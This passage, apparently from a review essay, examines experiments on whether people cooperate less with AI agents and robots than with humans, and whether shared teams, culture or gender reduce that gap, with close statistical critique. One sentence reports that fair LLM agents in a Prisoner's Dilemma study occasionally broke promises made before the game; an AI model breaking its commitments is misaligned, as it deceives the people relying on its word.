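Mutzner and colleagues attribute the result to the anonymous feedback, and their data support this explanation. The program either gave all 100 tokens every round, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. These large differences in behaviour barely affected how much participants gave. If people barely responded to whether the fourth player contributed everything or nothing, they were unlikely to respond to its label.

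The public goods game also makes it difficult to treat the AI worse than anyone else. One third of the benefit that a token brings to the other players goes to the AI and two thirds to the two humans, so a player who withholds a token from the AI withholds twice as much from people. In the bargaining game, by contrast, a player can offer 2 points to the AI and 3 to the human. These experiments are therefore compatible. People appear to discriminate against a machine when they can single it out, and may not when its payoff is tied to other people's.

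### Rewards, punishments and shared norms

*Rewards and Punishments Help Humans Overcome Biases Against Cooperation Partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), a larger public goods experiment, did find a machine penalty. Nearly 2,000 people played repeatedly with partners they assumed to be either humans or machines. Mutzner and colleagues point out that participants who thought they were playing with machines believed all their partners were machines, whereas participants in their own study knew that most members of their groups were human. This difference fits the argument about common fate, because someone whose partners are all machines can withhold contributions without hurting a person.

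Makovi and colleagues tested whether letting players reward or punish one another would remove the penalty. Each option alone increased cooperation with partners assumed to be machines, but a gap remained. Offering both closed the gap, because the combination increased cooperation with assumed machines but not with assumed humans. This would be expected if people already feel some obligation to other humans and need an outside incentive to treat machines the same way.

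Rewarding or punishing a machine makes sense only if people believe that it responds. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, an earlier study of a small artificial society of humans and bots, reports that participants thought bots behaved as though they wanted money and wanted to avoid a ban from an online community, because somebody had programmed them to. Participants did not think bots actually had these desires. The study also indicates that trust depends on whether people think there is agreement about cooperative norms. If participants learn that others consider it normal to cooperate with machines, they may do so without first feeling sympathy for the machines.

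### Conversation and repeated play

Most of the evidence for exploitation comes from single encounters, but *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied repeated ones. In a laboratory, 234 people each played seven games, keeping the same partner throughout each game. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing.

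With payoffs like these, even a selfish player may do best by cooperating. Against a partner who stops cooperating after any defection, a cooperator earns an average of 150 points over five rounds. Someone who defects from the start earns 37 points in the first round and about 68 in the remaining rounds, for a total of about 105.

| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
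| AI chatbot | None | 49% |
| AI chatbot | Before the first round of each game | 84% |
| AI chatbot | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | About 77% |

The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. One conversation before the game raised cooperation, and chatting before every round added less than a point. With chat, participants cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person, although the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that there is no sign of a machine penalty once partners can communicate.

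The chatbot also behaved differently from the human partners. It opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, but punished defection for longer than humans did. In this experiment, unlike Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues', a partner's identity and behaviour changed together, so the advantage of a reliable partner could have hidden a small penalty for the label. The experiment also had no group of people playing other people without chat, so it is unclear from the 49 per cent whether the penalty existed before the conversation.

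Participants used different strategies with the two partners, although the totals don't show this. Against a human, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, copying the partner's previous move (40 per cent). Against the AI, it was cooperating unconditionally (40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent against a human). These estimates are uncertain because so few partners defected that the two strategies usually led to the same choices. If they are right, people watched the machine less closely than they watched a person, which suggests trust rather than the wariness people usually show towards outsiders.

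People do not always cooperate with a language model as much as with another person, even when they can talk to it. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with 1,152 participants, in which each agent had one of three characters. Cooperative agents aimed to help their human partner, selfish agents considered only their own earnings, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the common interest, with a slight preference for their own. In the version published in 2026, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds, knew whether it was human, and exchanged messages with it before choosing.

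People cooperated with fair agents about as much as with humans, but significantly less with selfish or cooperative agents. They had reason to distrust the selfish agents, but the cooperative agents almost always cooperated. People's lower cooperation with the cooperative agents resembles the exploitation in the American trust game. It also helps to explain why Anwar and Georgalos's chatbot did well. The chatbot was friendly at first but retaliated, so people lost out by exploiting it.

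### An outsider or something owed less

Karpus and colleagues argued in 2021 that machines are not simply another out-group. Balliet and colleagues found that people usually cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, but participants in the Karpus study expected as much cooperation from an AI as from a human.

The argument rules out only out-group treatment that works through distrust. In the trust game between American partisans, receivers kept all the money more often when the sender came from the rival party, so people can exploit human outsiders too. The gap between machines and humans in the American trust game was about twice as large as the gap between parties (41 points compared with 20), but the stakes and samples differed.

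The Japanese results are harder to reconcile with the claim that people treat machines as outsiders by default. People in all 42 nations that Romano and colleagues studied, Japan included, gave more to compatriots than to other partners. If machines were automatically outsiders, people in Japan should have discriminated against them as well. People in Japan may draw the line between humans and machines less sharply, but then the boundary would depend on what people have learnt about machines, and machines would not be outsiders by default.

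The idea that people feel less obligation to machines explains more of the evidence. It fits the findings that people expect machines and humans to cooperate equally, that Americans don't feel guilty about exploiting machines, and that people cooperate more when a human receives the earnings and often cooperate when it is in their interest. It does not easily explain why players offered AI delegates less, unless people feel that someone who sends a machine to bargain has given up part of their claim to fair treatment.

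A direct test would compare a machine with a human insider and a human outsider. The experiments on the machine penalty mostly used an anonymous human instead, whom participants may have seen as an insider. Karpus and colleagues note that workers on the platform where they recruited their American participants tend to favour one another, which may explain some of the advantage they measured for human partners. Experimenters can also change how much a machine has in common with the participant, for example by giving it a gender, as Bazazi and colleagues did, or signs of a particular culture. If people cooperate less with machines only because they feel no obligation to them, such changes should have little effect unless they also make the machine seem more like someone who can be wronged.

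## Machines that share a team, a culture or a choice with the person

A machine can be on the same team as a person, have a face typical of the person's country, or give the same answer to a question. Experimenters have tested all three similarities, but only the culture test used a social dilemma.

### Giving the same answer

Deschrijver and Ramsey found that people give more money to a stranger whose estimate of a number of dots matches their own, even when nobody mentions groups. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) tested whether the stranger has to be human. They recruited 500 people online in the United States. About half allocated money to a supposed earlier participant, and the other half to a supposed AI agent.

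Participants saw a cloud of blue dots for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it contained more or fewer dots than a stated number. The cloud always contained exactly that number, so neither answer was correct. Participants then decided how much money the other person or the AI agent would get, depending on the recipient's answer to the same question. They chose columns from matrices like Tajfel's, adapted for a single recipient. One row gave the points the recipient would get for having answered "less", and the other gave the points for "more". Participants did not know which answer the recipient had given, so each choice set both the reward for agreeing with them and the reward for disagreeing.

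Zhuang and colleagues swapped the rows on some trials and calculated three pull scores. These run from −12, when the participant favoured a disagreeing recipient as strongly as possible, to 12, when they favoured an agreeing one as strongly as possible, and zero means that agreement made no difference. For the AI agent, the average score was 3.5 when favouritism conflicted with giving the largest combined total and 3.0 when it conflicted with giving equal rewards.

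The third score, which averaged 1.3, compares participants' preference for the largest lead with their preference for the largest gains. Someone who goes for the largest lead gives an agreeing recipient fewer points just to widen the gap between agreeing and disagreeing. In a minimal group experiment, that choice puts one group ahead of another. Some participants leaned towards it here, even though there was only one recipient and so nobody to put ahead of anyone else.

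All three scores were above zero for both the human and the AI agent. The estimated effect of recipient type was 0.047 (95 per cent interval −0.52 to 0.61). The AI agent's three scores average about 2.6, so favouritism towards the two recipients could differ by about a fifth in either direction, but probably not by much more.

Zhuang and colleagues expected a stronger bias in the AI condition because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust or reject a machine's decisions even when they are more accurate than a person's. Participants in that condition answered questions about their trust in AI, familiarity with it and attitude towards it. None of the answers predicted the pull scores, with correlations from −0.09 to 0.06.

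A pull score compares the amounts the same recipient gets for agreeing and for disagreeing. It therefore measures the effect of similarity for each kind of recipient, and a general reluctance to give money to machines would largely cancel out. The equal scores are still compatible with a machine penalty, in which people give less to the AI than to the human.

The task also lacked mutual dependence, because the recipient made no choice that could affect the participant. In the American trust game, people who exploited an AI gained 30 points. Zhuang and colleagues' participants could not keep any of the money, so the experiment could not detect whether people would treat an AI badly for personal gain.

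The favouritism is harder to explain with theories based on expectations, because the participants and the AI agent did not depend on each other. Under bounded generalized reciprocity, participants had little reason to reward an anonymous AI agent for agreeing, since they had no reason to expect a favour from it. Fischer's theory of subjective expected relative similarity gives them no reason to reward it, because the agent did not choose whether to cooperate. Ramsey's suggestion that people find a mismatch mildly unpleasant, whoever it is with, fits better.

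A simpler explanation is that participants rewarded accuracy. Someone who thinks there were more than 40 dots will also think that an agent who said "more" did the task well and deserves more money. Deschrijver and Ramsey could answer this objection for human recipients, because people also favoured strangers whose coin toss matched theirs, and a coin toss takes no skill. Zhuang and colleagues used only the dot task. They acknowledge that people might respond differently if they knew that counting dots is trivial for a computer, and their instructions implied that the AI would make mistakes.

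Zhuang and colleagues told participants that their points would determine how much money went to the recipient, but deliberately did not explain what an AI agent would do with it. Von Schenk and colleagues found that experimenters differ widely on this point. In some of the more than 160 experiments covered by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, a "token player" collects the machine's earnings. Zhuang and colleagues' participants may have assumed that a person would get the AI's money, in which case they were treating two people alike.

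Some 32 of the 500 participants doubted that the other participant existed or questioned the idea of paying an AI, but leaving them out did not significantly change the scores. The experimenters assigned people to the human or the AI condition by the day they took part, with 50 to 100 people a day. Differences between the people recruited on different days could have hidden or created a difference between the conditions.

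### A face from the same culture

In the experiment in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019), 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a social dilemma, with the same partner. Two cooperators got 5 points each and two defectors got 4 each. If only one player defected, that player got 7 and the other got 2. Each point earned a ticket in a lottery for about $30.

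The experimenters told participants that their partner was either another participant or an autonomous machine. In both cases the partner was a script that defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. A participant who cooperated throughout would earn 97 points (2 in the first round and 5 in each of the other 19), while one who defected throughout would earn 80. Anyone who worked out the pattern therefore had a selfish reason to cooperate, whether they thought the partner was a person or a machine.

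The partner appeared on screen as a face typical of either the United States or Japan. The researchers hoped to use cross-categorisation, in which membership of a favoured category offsets membership of an unfavoured one. They expected participants to see a machine as an outsider by default, and they expected a face from the participants' own culture to offset this.

When the partner had a face from the other culture, cooperation averaged 41 per cent with supposed humans and 34 per cent with supposed machines, a gap that was just statistically significant (p = 0.042). There was no gap when the partner's face was from the participant's own culture. The researchers concluded that a shared culture can reduce the bias against machines.

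The experiment does not establish that sharing a culture changed the gap. The researchers analysed the two halves of the experiment separately and found a significant gap in one and no significant gap in the other. The halves need to be compared directly, because an effect of the same size can reach significance in one sample and miss it in another by chance. The gap shrank by about 7 points between the two halves, but the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

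The published averages also suggest that people did not simply become kinder to machines. The first row of the table below gives the reported rates. The second row is inferred from the reported averages for each emotional expression, which come to about 37 per cent overall, and from the lack of a gap between humans and machines.

| Partner's face | Supposed human | Supposed machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
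| From the other culture | 41% | 34% | 38% |
| From the participant's own culture | about 37% | about 37% | 37% |

Participants cooperated about 3 points more with machines that had a face from their own culture than with machines that had a foreign face, but about 4 points less with humans when the face was from their own culture. Together these differences closed the gap between humans and machines, and more than half of the change came from lower cooperation with humans. Each difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so neither is distinguishable from zero.

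The method used earlier for nurses and teachers also applies here, because the experimenters recruited in both countries. It gives a similarity effect of 37.3 − 37.8, or −0.5 points, so sharing a culture with the partner did not increase cooperation over the whole experiment.

The researchers report that when partners showed no emotion, participants tended to cooperate more with humans from the other culture than with humans from their own. They suggest that people may overcompensate to avoid seeming racist, and would feel no such pressure with a machine. If so, the experiment may have detected favouritism towards participants' own culture only with machines, because politeness hid it with humans. This explanation is possible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and it depends on the uncertain 3-point rise for machines.

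A face is also a rough sign of culture. About 77 per cent of the American participants described themselves as Caucasian, so the Caucasian face used to represent Americans did not match the ethnicity of many of the others. In a separate check, Japanese participants identified this face as American more easily than Americans did. If the faces were a weak sign of culture, any real effect of similarity would look smaller.

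The American and Japanese participants did not differ significantly in how they treated machines in the repeated dilemma, where the partner opened by defecting. Karpus and colleagues did find a difference in the trust game, but there the partner had already cooperated.

### Joy and regret

The partner's face could also show emotion, and this made a larger difference than the partner's culture or whether it was supposedly a person or a machine. A cooperative partner showed joy when both players cooperated and regret when it had exploited the participant. A competitive partner showed regret when both cooperated, as though it had missed a chance to exploit the participant, and joy when it had done so. Both kinds of partner looked sad when both players defected. A neutral partner never changed its expression.

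| Partner's expressions | Cooperation, face from the other culture | Cooperation, face from own culture |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45% | 46% |
| Neutral | 39% | 37% |
| Competitive | 29% | 29% |

Cooperative expressions produced about 16 points more cooperation than competitive ones, more than twice the largest gap between humans and machines. The partner's moves followed the same scripted rule in every condition. A participant who cooperated in the first round always lost out, then saw the partner look sorry, pleased or neutral. The difference between cooperative and neutral expressions was smaller and not statistically significant, so much of the effect arose because a partner that looked pleased to win at the participant's expense discouraged cooperation.

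Among participants who saw a foreign face, the gap in cooperation between human and machine partners also depended on emotion. Participants cooperated more with humans than with machines when the partner's expressions were neutral or competitive, but not significantly more when the expressions were cooperative. Here the researchers directly tested whether the gap differed between expressions, and it did (p = 0.032), so the conclusion about emotion is firmer than the one about culture.

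The researchers based their prediction on work by Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides, who argue that people use categories such as race mainly to guess who is allied with whom. Kurzban and colleagues found that people readily dropped a guess based on race once the other person had said whether they intended to cooperate. On this view, a face from the same culture matters only when people have no better evidence. A partner's expression of regret after defecting is more direct evidence of what the partner will do next, so it should outweigh the face.

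That argument is close to the belief explanation of favouritism. Abrahao and colleagues' experiment with Airbnb users also fits this explanation, since a good reputation outweighed similarity there. An expression of regret suggests that a machine may cooperate, without making it resemble the participant. It could also make the machine seem able to feel sorry, and so more like someone to whom people owe something. The experimenters did not ask participants what they expected their partner to do, so the results do not separate these two effects.

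Conduct also mattered when researchers replaced the script with language models. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, the fair agents drew as much cooperation as humans did. Like the human participants, they occasionally broke promises they had made before the game, but they still established cooperation as the norm. They may have succeeded partly because they behaved as people do, a kind of similarity that a face or a label cannot provide. Their readiness to protect their own interests may also have discouraged participants from exploiting them. Since the fair agents had both qualities, the experiment does not show which one mattered.

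### Robots on the same team

Teams allow a cleaner test than culture because experimenters can assign them at random. Experimenters can also put humans and robots on both teams, which shows whether people care more about a player's team or about whether it is human or a robot.

Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, brought 81 students at New Mexico State University into a laboratory, four at a time. The experimenter drew two teams by lot, each with two students and two robots, and gave each player an armband in their team's colour. The teams then competed to guess the prices of items such as a couch or a watch. Each team's answer was the average of its members' guesses, and the closer team won the round.

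After each round, one member of the winning team chose how loud a blast of noise each of the eight players would hear, from 80 decibels (about as loud as piano practice) to 135 (a rock band). In reality, each student played alone against simulated players, won half the rounds, chose the noise levels four times and never heard anything above 100 decibels.

Students gave softer blasts to their own team than to the other team, and softer blasts to humans than to robots. The team mattered far more, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside) of 0.59, compared with 0.18 for the difference between humans and robots. Students also gave softer blasts to robots on their own team than to humans on the other team. Fraune had found the same result in earlier experiments with robots less than a foot tall that had little more than a head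 and a pair of eyes.

Some groups of students had humanoid Nao robots, which greeted them in English, as teammates and opponents. Others had iRobot Creates, which have the body of a robot vacuum cleaner and only beeped. Students distinguished less between humans and the humanoid robots than between humans and the beeping ones. But even students with beeping robots spared their robot teammates more than their human opponents.

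When team membership was more relevant to what the students were doing than the difference between humans and robots, they identified with their team, and their in-group could include a robot. This challenges the idea that people automatically treat machines as an out-group because they aren't human. However, the students still favored human teammates over robot teammates.

The students may have treated the robots well partly because the experimenter had told them that the robots heard much as humans do and found the noise blasts about as unpleasant. The students rated the pain from the noise about the same for human and robot players, although they credited humans with far more capacity for experience in general. If a sense of obligation depends on whether a partner can be wronged, this instruction removed much of the usual difference between a human and a machine. A program that bargains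 over money would not have this advantage.

The students also had reasons other than loyalty to favour their teammates. Each team depended on all its members' guesses, so a loud blast to a teammate might have disturbed a player whom the student needed in the next round, while one to an opponent might have helped the student win. The computer also made blasts from the student's own team 15 per cent softer on average than blasts from the other team, so students could simply have been returning the favour. However, Fraune reports that participants in an earlier experiment had favoured their own team by a similar margin before they heard any noise from anyone else.

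### Feeling for a robot teammate

In *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, de Jong, Hortensius and colleagues (2021) also looked for favouritism in people's feelings about robots. Their four online experiments measured empathy and schadenfreude, which is pleasure at someone else's misfortune. The paper reports 361 participants in total, but the four samples it analyses add up to 298. One experiment used no teams, one used only human teams, and the last two, with 87 and 93 people, included robots.

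Pairs of players competed to respond fastest when a black square turned white. The faster pair won five points and the slower pair lost two. After each round, participants rated how good and how bad they felt about the outcome for each player, on scales from 0 to 1. All the other players were computer programs.

In the experiments with robots, the other players were supposedly one human and two robots, and participants teamed up with each in turn for a block of ten rounds. Each robot was therefore a teammate in one block and an opponent in the other two, so any change in participants' feelings towards it must come from the change of team or the order of the blocks, not from its appearance.

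Participants felt almost the same about a teammate's wins and losses as about their own, whether the teammate was a human or a robot. In the experiment with Cozmo, a small toy-like robot, they felt 0.38 less good when an opponent won than when they won themselves, whether the opponent was a human or a robot. They felt better when an opponent lost than when they lost themselves, by 0.35 for human opponents and 0.34 for robots. The experiment with the humanoid robot Nao produced a similar pattern. De Jong and colleagues had predicted a stronger bias with humans than with robots, and a stronger one with Nao than with Cozmo, but found no consistent support for either prediction.

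These ratings may mostly reflect whether the participant's own team had won, because one pair's win was always the other pair's loss in the same round. In the experiment with human teams, participants' average rating for feeling good was 0.74 when their teammate won and 0.68 when the opponents lost. It was 0.31 when they themselves lost and 0.30 when the opponents won. Someone who had no feelings about the opponents and just reported being pleased after a win and disappointed after a loss would give similar ratings. To separate schadenfreude from the pleasure of winning, researchers would need rounds in which an opponent loses something and the participant gains nothing.

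Participants' doubts about the other players also complicate the comparison between humans and robots. People favoured their teammates whether they believed they were playing with robots or thought the robots were humans. But those who believed they were playing with Cozmo had weaker feelings about it, and those who believed they were playing with Nao had stronger ones. This exploratory analysis conflicts with the overall finding that the type of player made no difference.

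### Why these measures are not cooperation

A person has to give something up to cooperate, but not to like a robot or rate its defeat as upsetting. People can take money from a partner they like, and they can cooperate with one they dislike because they benefit from it or think it is right.

Fraune's students show how much people's feelings can differ from their behaviour. They rated each kind of player from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they felt part of a group with it and how cooperative they felt towards it.

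| Player | Liking | Part of a group | Cooperative feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teammate | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Robot teammate | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Human opponent | 5.6 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Robot opponent | 5.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Students gave softer blasts to robot teammates than to human opponents, although they liked both equally and did not feel significantly more cooperative towards the robots. Their ratings of belonging to the same group followed the same pattern as the blasts. Students who felt closer to a teammate also gave that teammate softer blasts (the correlation was −0.40 for humans and −0.26 for robots), but there was no such link for opponents.

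Noise blasts are real behaviour, but they measure aggression, not cooperation. The rules also forced students to treat players unequally. Each noise level could go to only one player and the levels were 5 decibels apart, so with eight players the loudest blast had to be at least 35 decibels above the softest. Students chose to hurt opponents more, but this does not show that they would have harmed a human opponent for a robot's sake if they could have spared everyone. In Halevy's game with human groups, where people had a harmless option, they strongly preferred it.

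Sparing a teammate is also weak evidence of willingness to cooperate with it. In the price game, a student and a robot on the same team won and lost together, so neither could gain by exploiting the other. A test of cooperation would need to let the student gain by exploiting the robot. For example, it could repeat the Swiss officers' Prisoner's Dilemma and vary whether the partner is a robot or a human and whether the partner is on the student's team or the other team.

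Mutzner and colleagues came closer to this with their public goods game. They expected people to identify less with a group member labelled as an AI and so to contribute less, but this did not happen. However, every participant shared a group with the program and there was no rival group, so the experiment did not test whether sharing a group with a machine makes people more cooperative with it.

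### Choosing between human and AI workers

A more direct comparison is under way. In *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Shan and Yang (2026) registered a plan for two experiments with 300 people each. Participants act as employers who divide tasks between two workers. The first worker is always a human from the participant's own group, while the second is a human or an AI from either the same group or the other one. Every participant sees all four combinations.

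The groups are Democrats and Republicans in one experiment, and people who prefer Klee and people who prefer Kandinsky in the other. For the AI workers, Chen and colleagues chose the models that political scientists had rated as leaning furthest towards each party, and asked other models which painter they preferred. The employer's bonus depends on one randomly chosen round, and real workers or models then carry out the tasks from that round.

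In this design, employers lose money when they favour a less productive worker. Each worker's productivity is fixed within a round but changes between rounds, and each employer makes 22 decisions for each pair of workers. Suppose an employer has ten tasks to assign, each earning 2 tokens if the human insider does it and 3 if the AI does. Giving all ten to the AI earns 30 tokens, while splitting them equally earns 25, so the employer gives up 5 tokens to give the human half the work. By varying these rates, the experimenters can estimate how much money people will give up to favour a particular kind of worker. The matrices in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment could not measure this, because participants' own money was never at stake.

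The four pairings also separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of sharing a group. In an invented example, the second worker gets 50 per cent of the tasks as a human insider, 42 as a human outsider, 40 as an AI insider and 33 as an AI outsider. Sharing a group adds 8 points for a human worker and 7 for an AI, while being human adds 9 or 10 points. That pattern would mean that people favour similar machines about as much as they favour similar humans, but give machines fewer tasks for some other reason. If the AI got 35 per cent as either an insider or an outsider, sharing a group would matter only between humans.

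The comparison will share some weaknesses with earlier experiments. Employers know that human workers are paid and that an AI model has no use for money, so some may favour humans out of concern for their income. Participants may also doubt that a model can really prefer Klee. Assigning tasks differs from playing a social dilemma, because a worker cannot return a favour or take advantage of the employer. Chen and colleagues gave 31 December 2026 as the study's end date and have registered no results.

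## Machines given a gender

Many of the machines that people talk to already have a gender. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) points out that Apple's, Amazon's and Google's voice assistants all have feminine voices by default. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes a robust tendency to assume an AI system is male unless something marks it as female. A gendered machine shares a gender with about half of its users, so researchers can use gender, as they used teams and faces, to test whether people cooperate more with a machine that resembles them.

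### Eight kinds of partner

In July 2023, Bazazi and colleagues recruited 223 women and 179 men in the United Kingdom to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 70, 100, 30 and 0 points. Participants met a new partner in every round. In the first two rounds, they saw only whether the partner was a human or a bot. In the other eight, which came in random order, they also saw the partner's gender, given as male, female, non-binary or fluid, or "does not identify with a gender". Participants chose to "go team" or "go solo" and predicted what the partner would do.

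A computer simulated all the partners and chose their moves at random, with equal chances of cooperating and defecting, so the partners' behaviour could not explain any difference between labels. The experimenters added random waits of one to five seconds between rounds to make the matching look real. But participants met ten supposed strangers in quick succession, which may have made them doubt that any were human. They also saw all eight labels one after another, so they could easily guess that the experiment was about gender.

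The instructions told participants that the bots had learned by watching humans play and by playing each other, and that each bot then had to identify with a gender based on this experience. A participant could reasonably infer that a "female" bot had learned to play as women do. A feminine voice on a phone doesn't suggest this, so the gender label may matter more in this experiment than a voice does in a product.

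### What people expected of women and men

Participants cooperated with humans 50.7 per cent of the time and with AI partners 47.8 per cent of the time, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.105). In the American Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the gap was 13 percentage points. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that giving their AI partners a gender made them seem more human, but say that testing this would require an experiment that varies only the gender cues.

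| Partner's gender | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 7.2 points |
| Non-binary or fluid | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 points |
| None | 49.0% | 48.5% | 0.5 points |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | −1.2 points |

The table gives their suggestion little support. The gap was close to zero for partners without a gender and largest for female ones, although saying that a partner "does not identify with a gender" may itself make it sound human. Only the gap for female partners was statistically significant (p = 0.038). If being an AI made no difference, at least one of four such comparisons would still have a p-value this low about one time in seven.

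The partner's gender affected cooperation much more than whether the partner was human. Across human and AI partners, participants cooperated with female partners 58.6 per cent of the time and with male partners 39.7 per cent of the time. Compared with partners without a gender, a female label raised cooperation by nine or ten percentage points and a male label lowered it by about as much.

Among participants who defected against a female partner, 48.6 per cent had predicted that she would cooperate, compared with 18.4 per cent of those who defected against a male partner. Bazazi and colleagues conclude that the motive to exploit was most common with female partners. However, these are percentages of defectors rather than of all participants, which makes them misleading when people expect different things from different partners.

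| Out of 100 decisions | Female partner | Non-binary or fluid partner | Partner without a gender | Male partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cooperation and cooperated | 53 | 44 | 42 | 29 |
| Expected cooperation and defected | 20 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| Expected defection and defected | 21 | 28 | 32 | 49 |
| Expected defection and cooperated | 6 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Defected, among those expecting cooperation | 28% | 34% | 31% | 28% |

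Participants expected 73 per cent of female partners to cooperate and 40 per cent of male ones, which accounts for nearly all of the 19-point difference in cooperation. Those who expected cooperation were equally willing to exploit female and male partners, and those who expected defection cooperated about a fifth of the time with either. Female partners were exploited in almost twice as many games because more participants expected them to cooperate and so had the chance to take advantage.

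Bazazi and colleagues consider these expectations justified, because women do cooperate more than men. In their own sample, women cooperated 52 per cent of the time and men 45 per cent, but participants expected a gap of 33 points rather than 7. The raters in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* exaggerated in the same way, though less. Some of the exaggeration may come from participants who had decided to defect and predicted defection to justify it.

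Participants seem to have been more willing to exploit AI partners than humans. When they defected, they had predicted cooperation 41.1 per cent of the time with an AI and 29.9 per cent with a human. A better measure is how often participants who expected cooperation defected. The published figures do not give this for each type of partner, but they limit what it can be. If participants cooperated despite predicting defection as often with AI as with humans, about 35 per cent of those who expected an AI to cooperate exploited it, compared with 25 per cent for a human. The AI figure is also higher under any other split the published figures allow. In the American trust game, people likewise expected as much from a machine as from a human but gave it less.

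The evidence on distrust is less consistent. According to the article's summary, participants distrusted male AI partners more than male humans, but according to its results section, distrust was the most common motive for defecting against male humans. Participants cooperated about equally often with both.

### Does sharing a gender help?

To find out whether similarity matters, one has to compare women and men as participants.

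| Participants | Female human | Male human | Female AI | Male AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 69% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| Men | 54% | 40% | 48% | 36% |

Women cooperated with female humans 31 points more often than with male humans, and men did so 14 points more often. The average of these two differences, 22.5 points, is the partner effect. An experiment with only women would have found very strong in-group favouritism, and one with only men would have found out-group favouritism.

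The similarity effect for human partners, calculated as it was for the nurses and teachers, is (69 + 40)/2 − (38 + 54)/2, or 8.5 points. The same calculations give smaller effects for AI partners.

| Effect on cooperation | Human partners | AI partners |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is female rather than male | 22.5 points | 14.5 points |
| Participant is a woman rather than a man | 6.5 points | 10.5 points |
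| Participant and partner share a gender | 8.5 points | 2.5 points |

Statisticians usually test for similarity with the interaction, which is how much more women favour female partners than men do. The interaction is 17 points for human partners (31 − 14) and 5 points for AI partners (17 − 12), twice the similarity effect in each case. Each of the four percentages behind an interaction has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the interaction has a standard error of about 7 points. The similarity effect has half that standard error, about 3.5 points, which gives it a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

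Similarity probably has a real effect with human partners, estimated at 8.5 points, though it could be anywhere from 2 to 15. With AI partners, the estimate is 2.5 points, and the true effect could easily be zero or even slightly negative. We can't conclude from this that similarity matters with humans but not with machines, because the two estimates differ by 6 points and the margin of error on that difference is about 10. The preference for female partners is too large to be chance with either humans or AI.

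These margins treat each choice as if a different person had made it, as Bazazi and colleagues did in their tests, but each participant chose eight times in the labelled rounds. Some people cooperate with nearly everyone, and comparing one person's choices for two partners cancels out this tendency. The margins on the partner and similarity effects are therefore probably too wide. The margins on the difference between women and men are too narrow, because eight choices by one woman give less information about women in general than one choice from each of eight women. The data are public, and an analysis that accounts for the repeated choices might detect a small similarity effect with AI.

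Men also cooperated less with AI partners (42.7 per cent) than with humans (47.9 per cent), a gap of borderline statistical significance, while women cooperated almost equally with AI partners (51.9 per cent) and humans (52.9 per cent). Jiang and colleagues likewise found that the preference for partners labelled as human came mainly from men. Their study had only 30 participants, however, and in the British experiment the gap between human and AI partners was about 4 points larger for men than for women, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

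### How the analysis produced homophily

Bazazi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about similarity. They report homophily, their word for cooperating more with similar partners, among women but not among men. Their conclusion differs because they used a weighted average as the baseline. With that baseline, the nurses in the earlier invented example seemed to favour one another even though similarity had no effect.

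The correct baseline for measuring a similarity effect adds the participant and partner effects instead of averaging the rates. Women cooperated with male and female humans 53.5 per cent of the time on average, people cooperated with female humans 61.5 per cent of the time, and the overall rate was about 50 per cent. Without a similarity effect, women would have cooperated with female humans about 65 per cent of the time (53.5 + 61.5 − 50).

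The table compares the two methods for human partners. The averaged baselines are approximate, because they are worked back from the published odds ratios.

| Pairing | Observed | Averaged baseline | Added baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with female partners | 69% | 58% | 65% |
| Women with male partners | 38% | 47% | 42% |
| Men with female partners | 54% | 52% | 58% |
| Men with male partners | 40% | 44% | 36% |

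Averaging pulls every baseline towards the middle. Women with female partners then appear to exceed the baseline by 11 points instead of 4, and women with male partners appear to fall short of it by 9 instead of 4. For men, the same error hides the effect, because they cooperated with male partners 4 points more than the added baseline but 4 points less than the averaged one.

Compared with the added baseline, cooperation is about 4 points higher in the two matched pairings and about 4 points lower in the two mixed ones. The gaps are always equal in size in a table with two kinds of participant and two kinds of partner, so the four percentages cannot establish that women favour their own gender and men do not. They fit equally well with everyone preferring both women and their own gender, or with only women having a special reason to avoid men.

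The figures for motives somewhat favour the second explanation. Women who defected against a male human had predicted his defection more often than the baseline implied (p = 0.002). Bazazi and colleagues list this as two findings, more distrust and less exploitation, but they are the same finding, because every defection counts as one or the other. The result fits Simpson's proposal that women defect mainly out of fear, but it is weak evidence because it depends on the averaged baseline and on the share of defectors. With AI partners, the effect was about half as large on the scale the study used and not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

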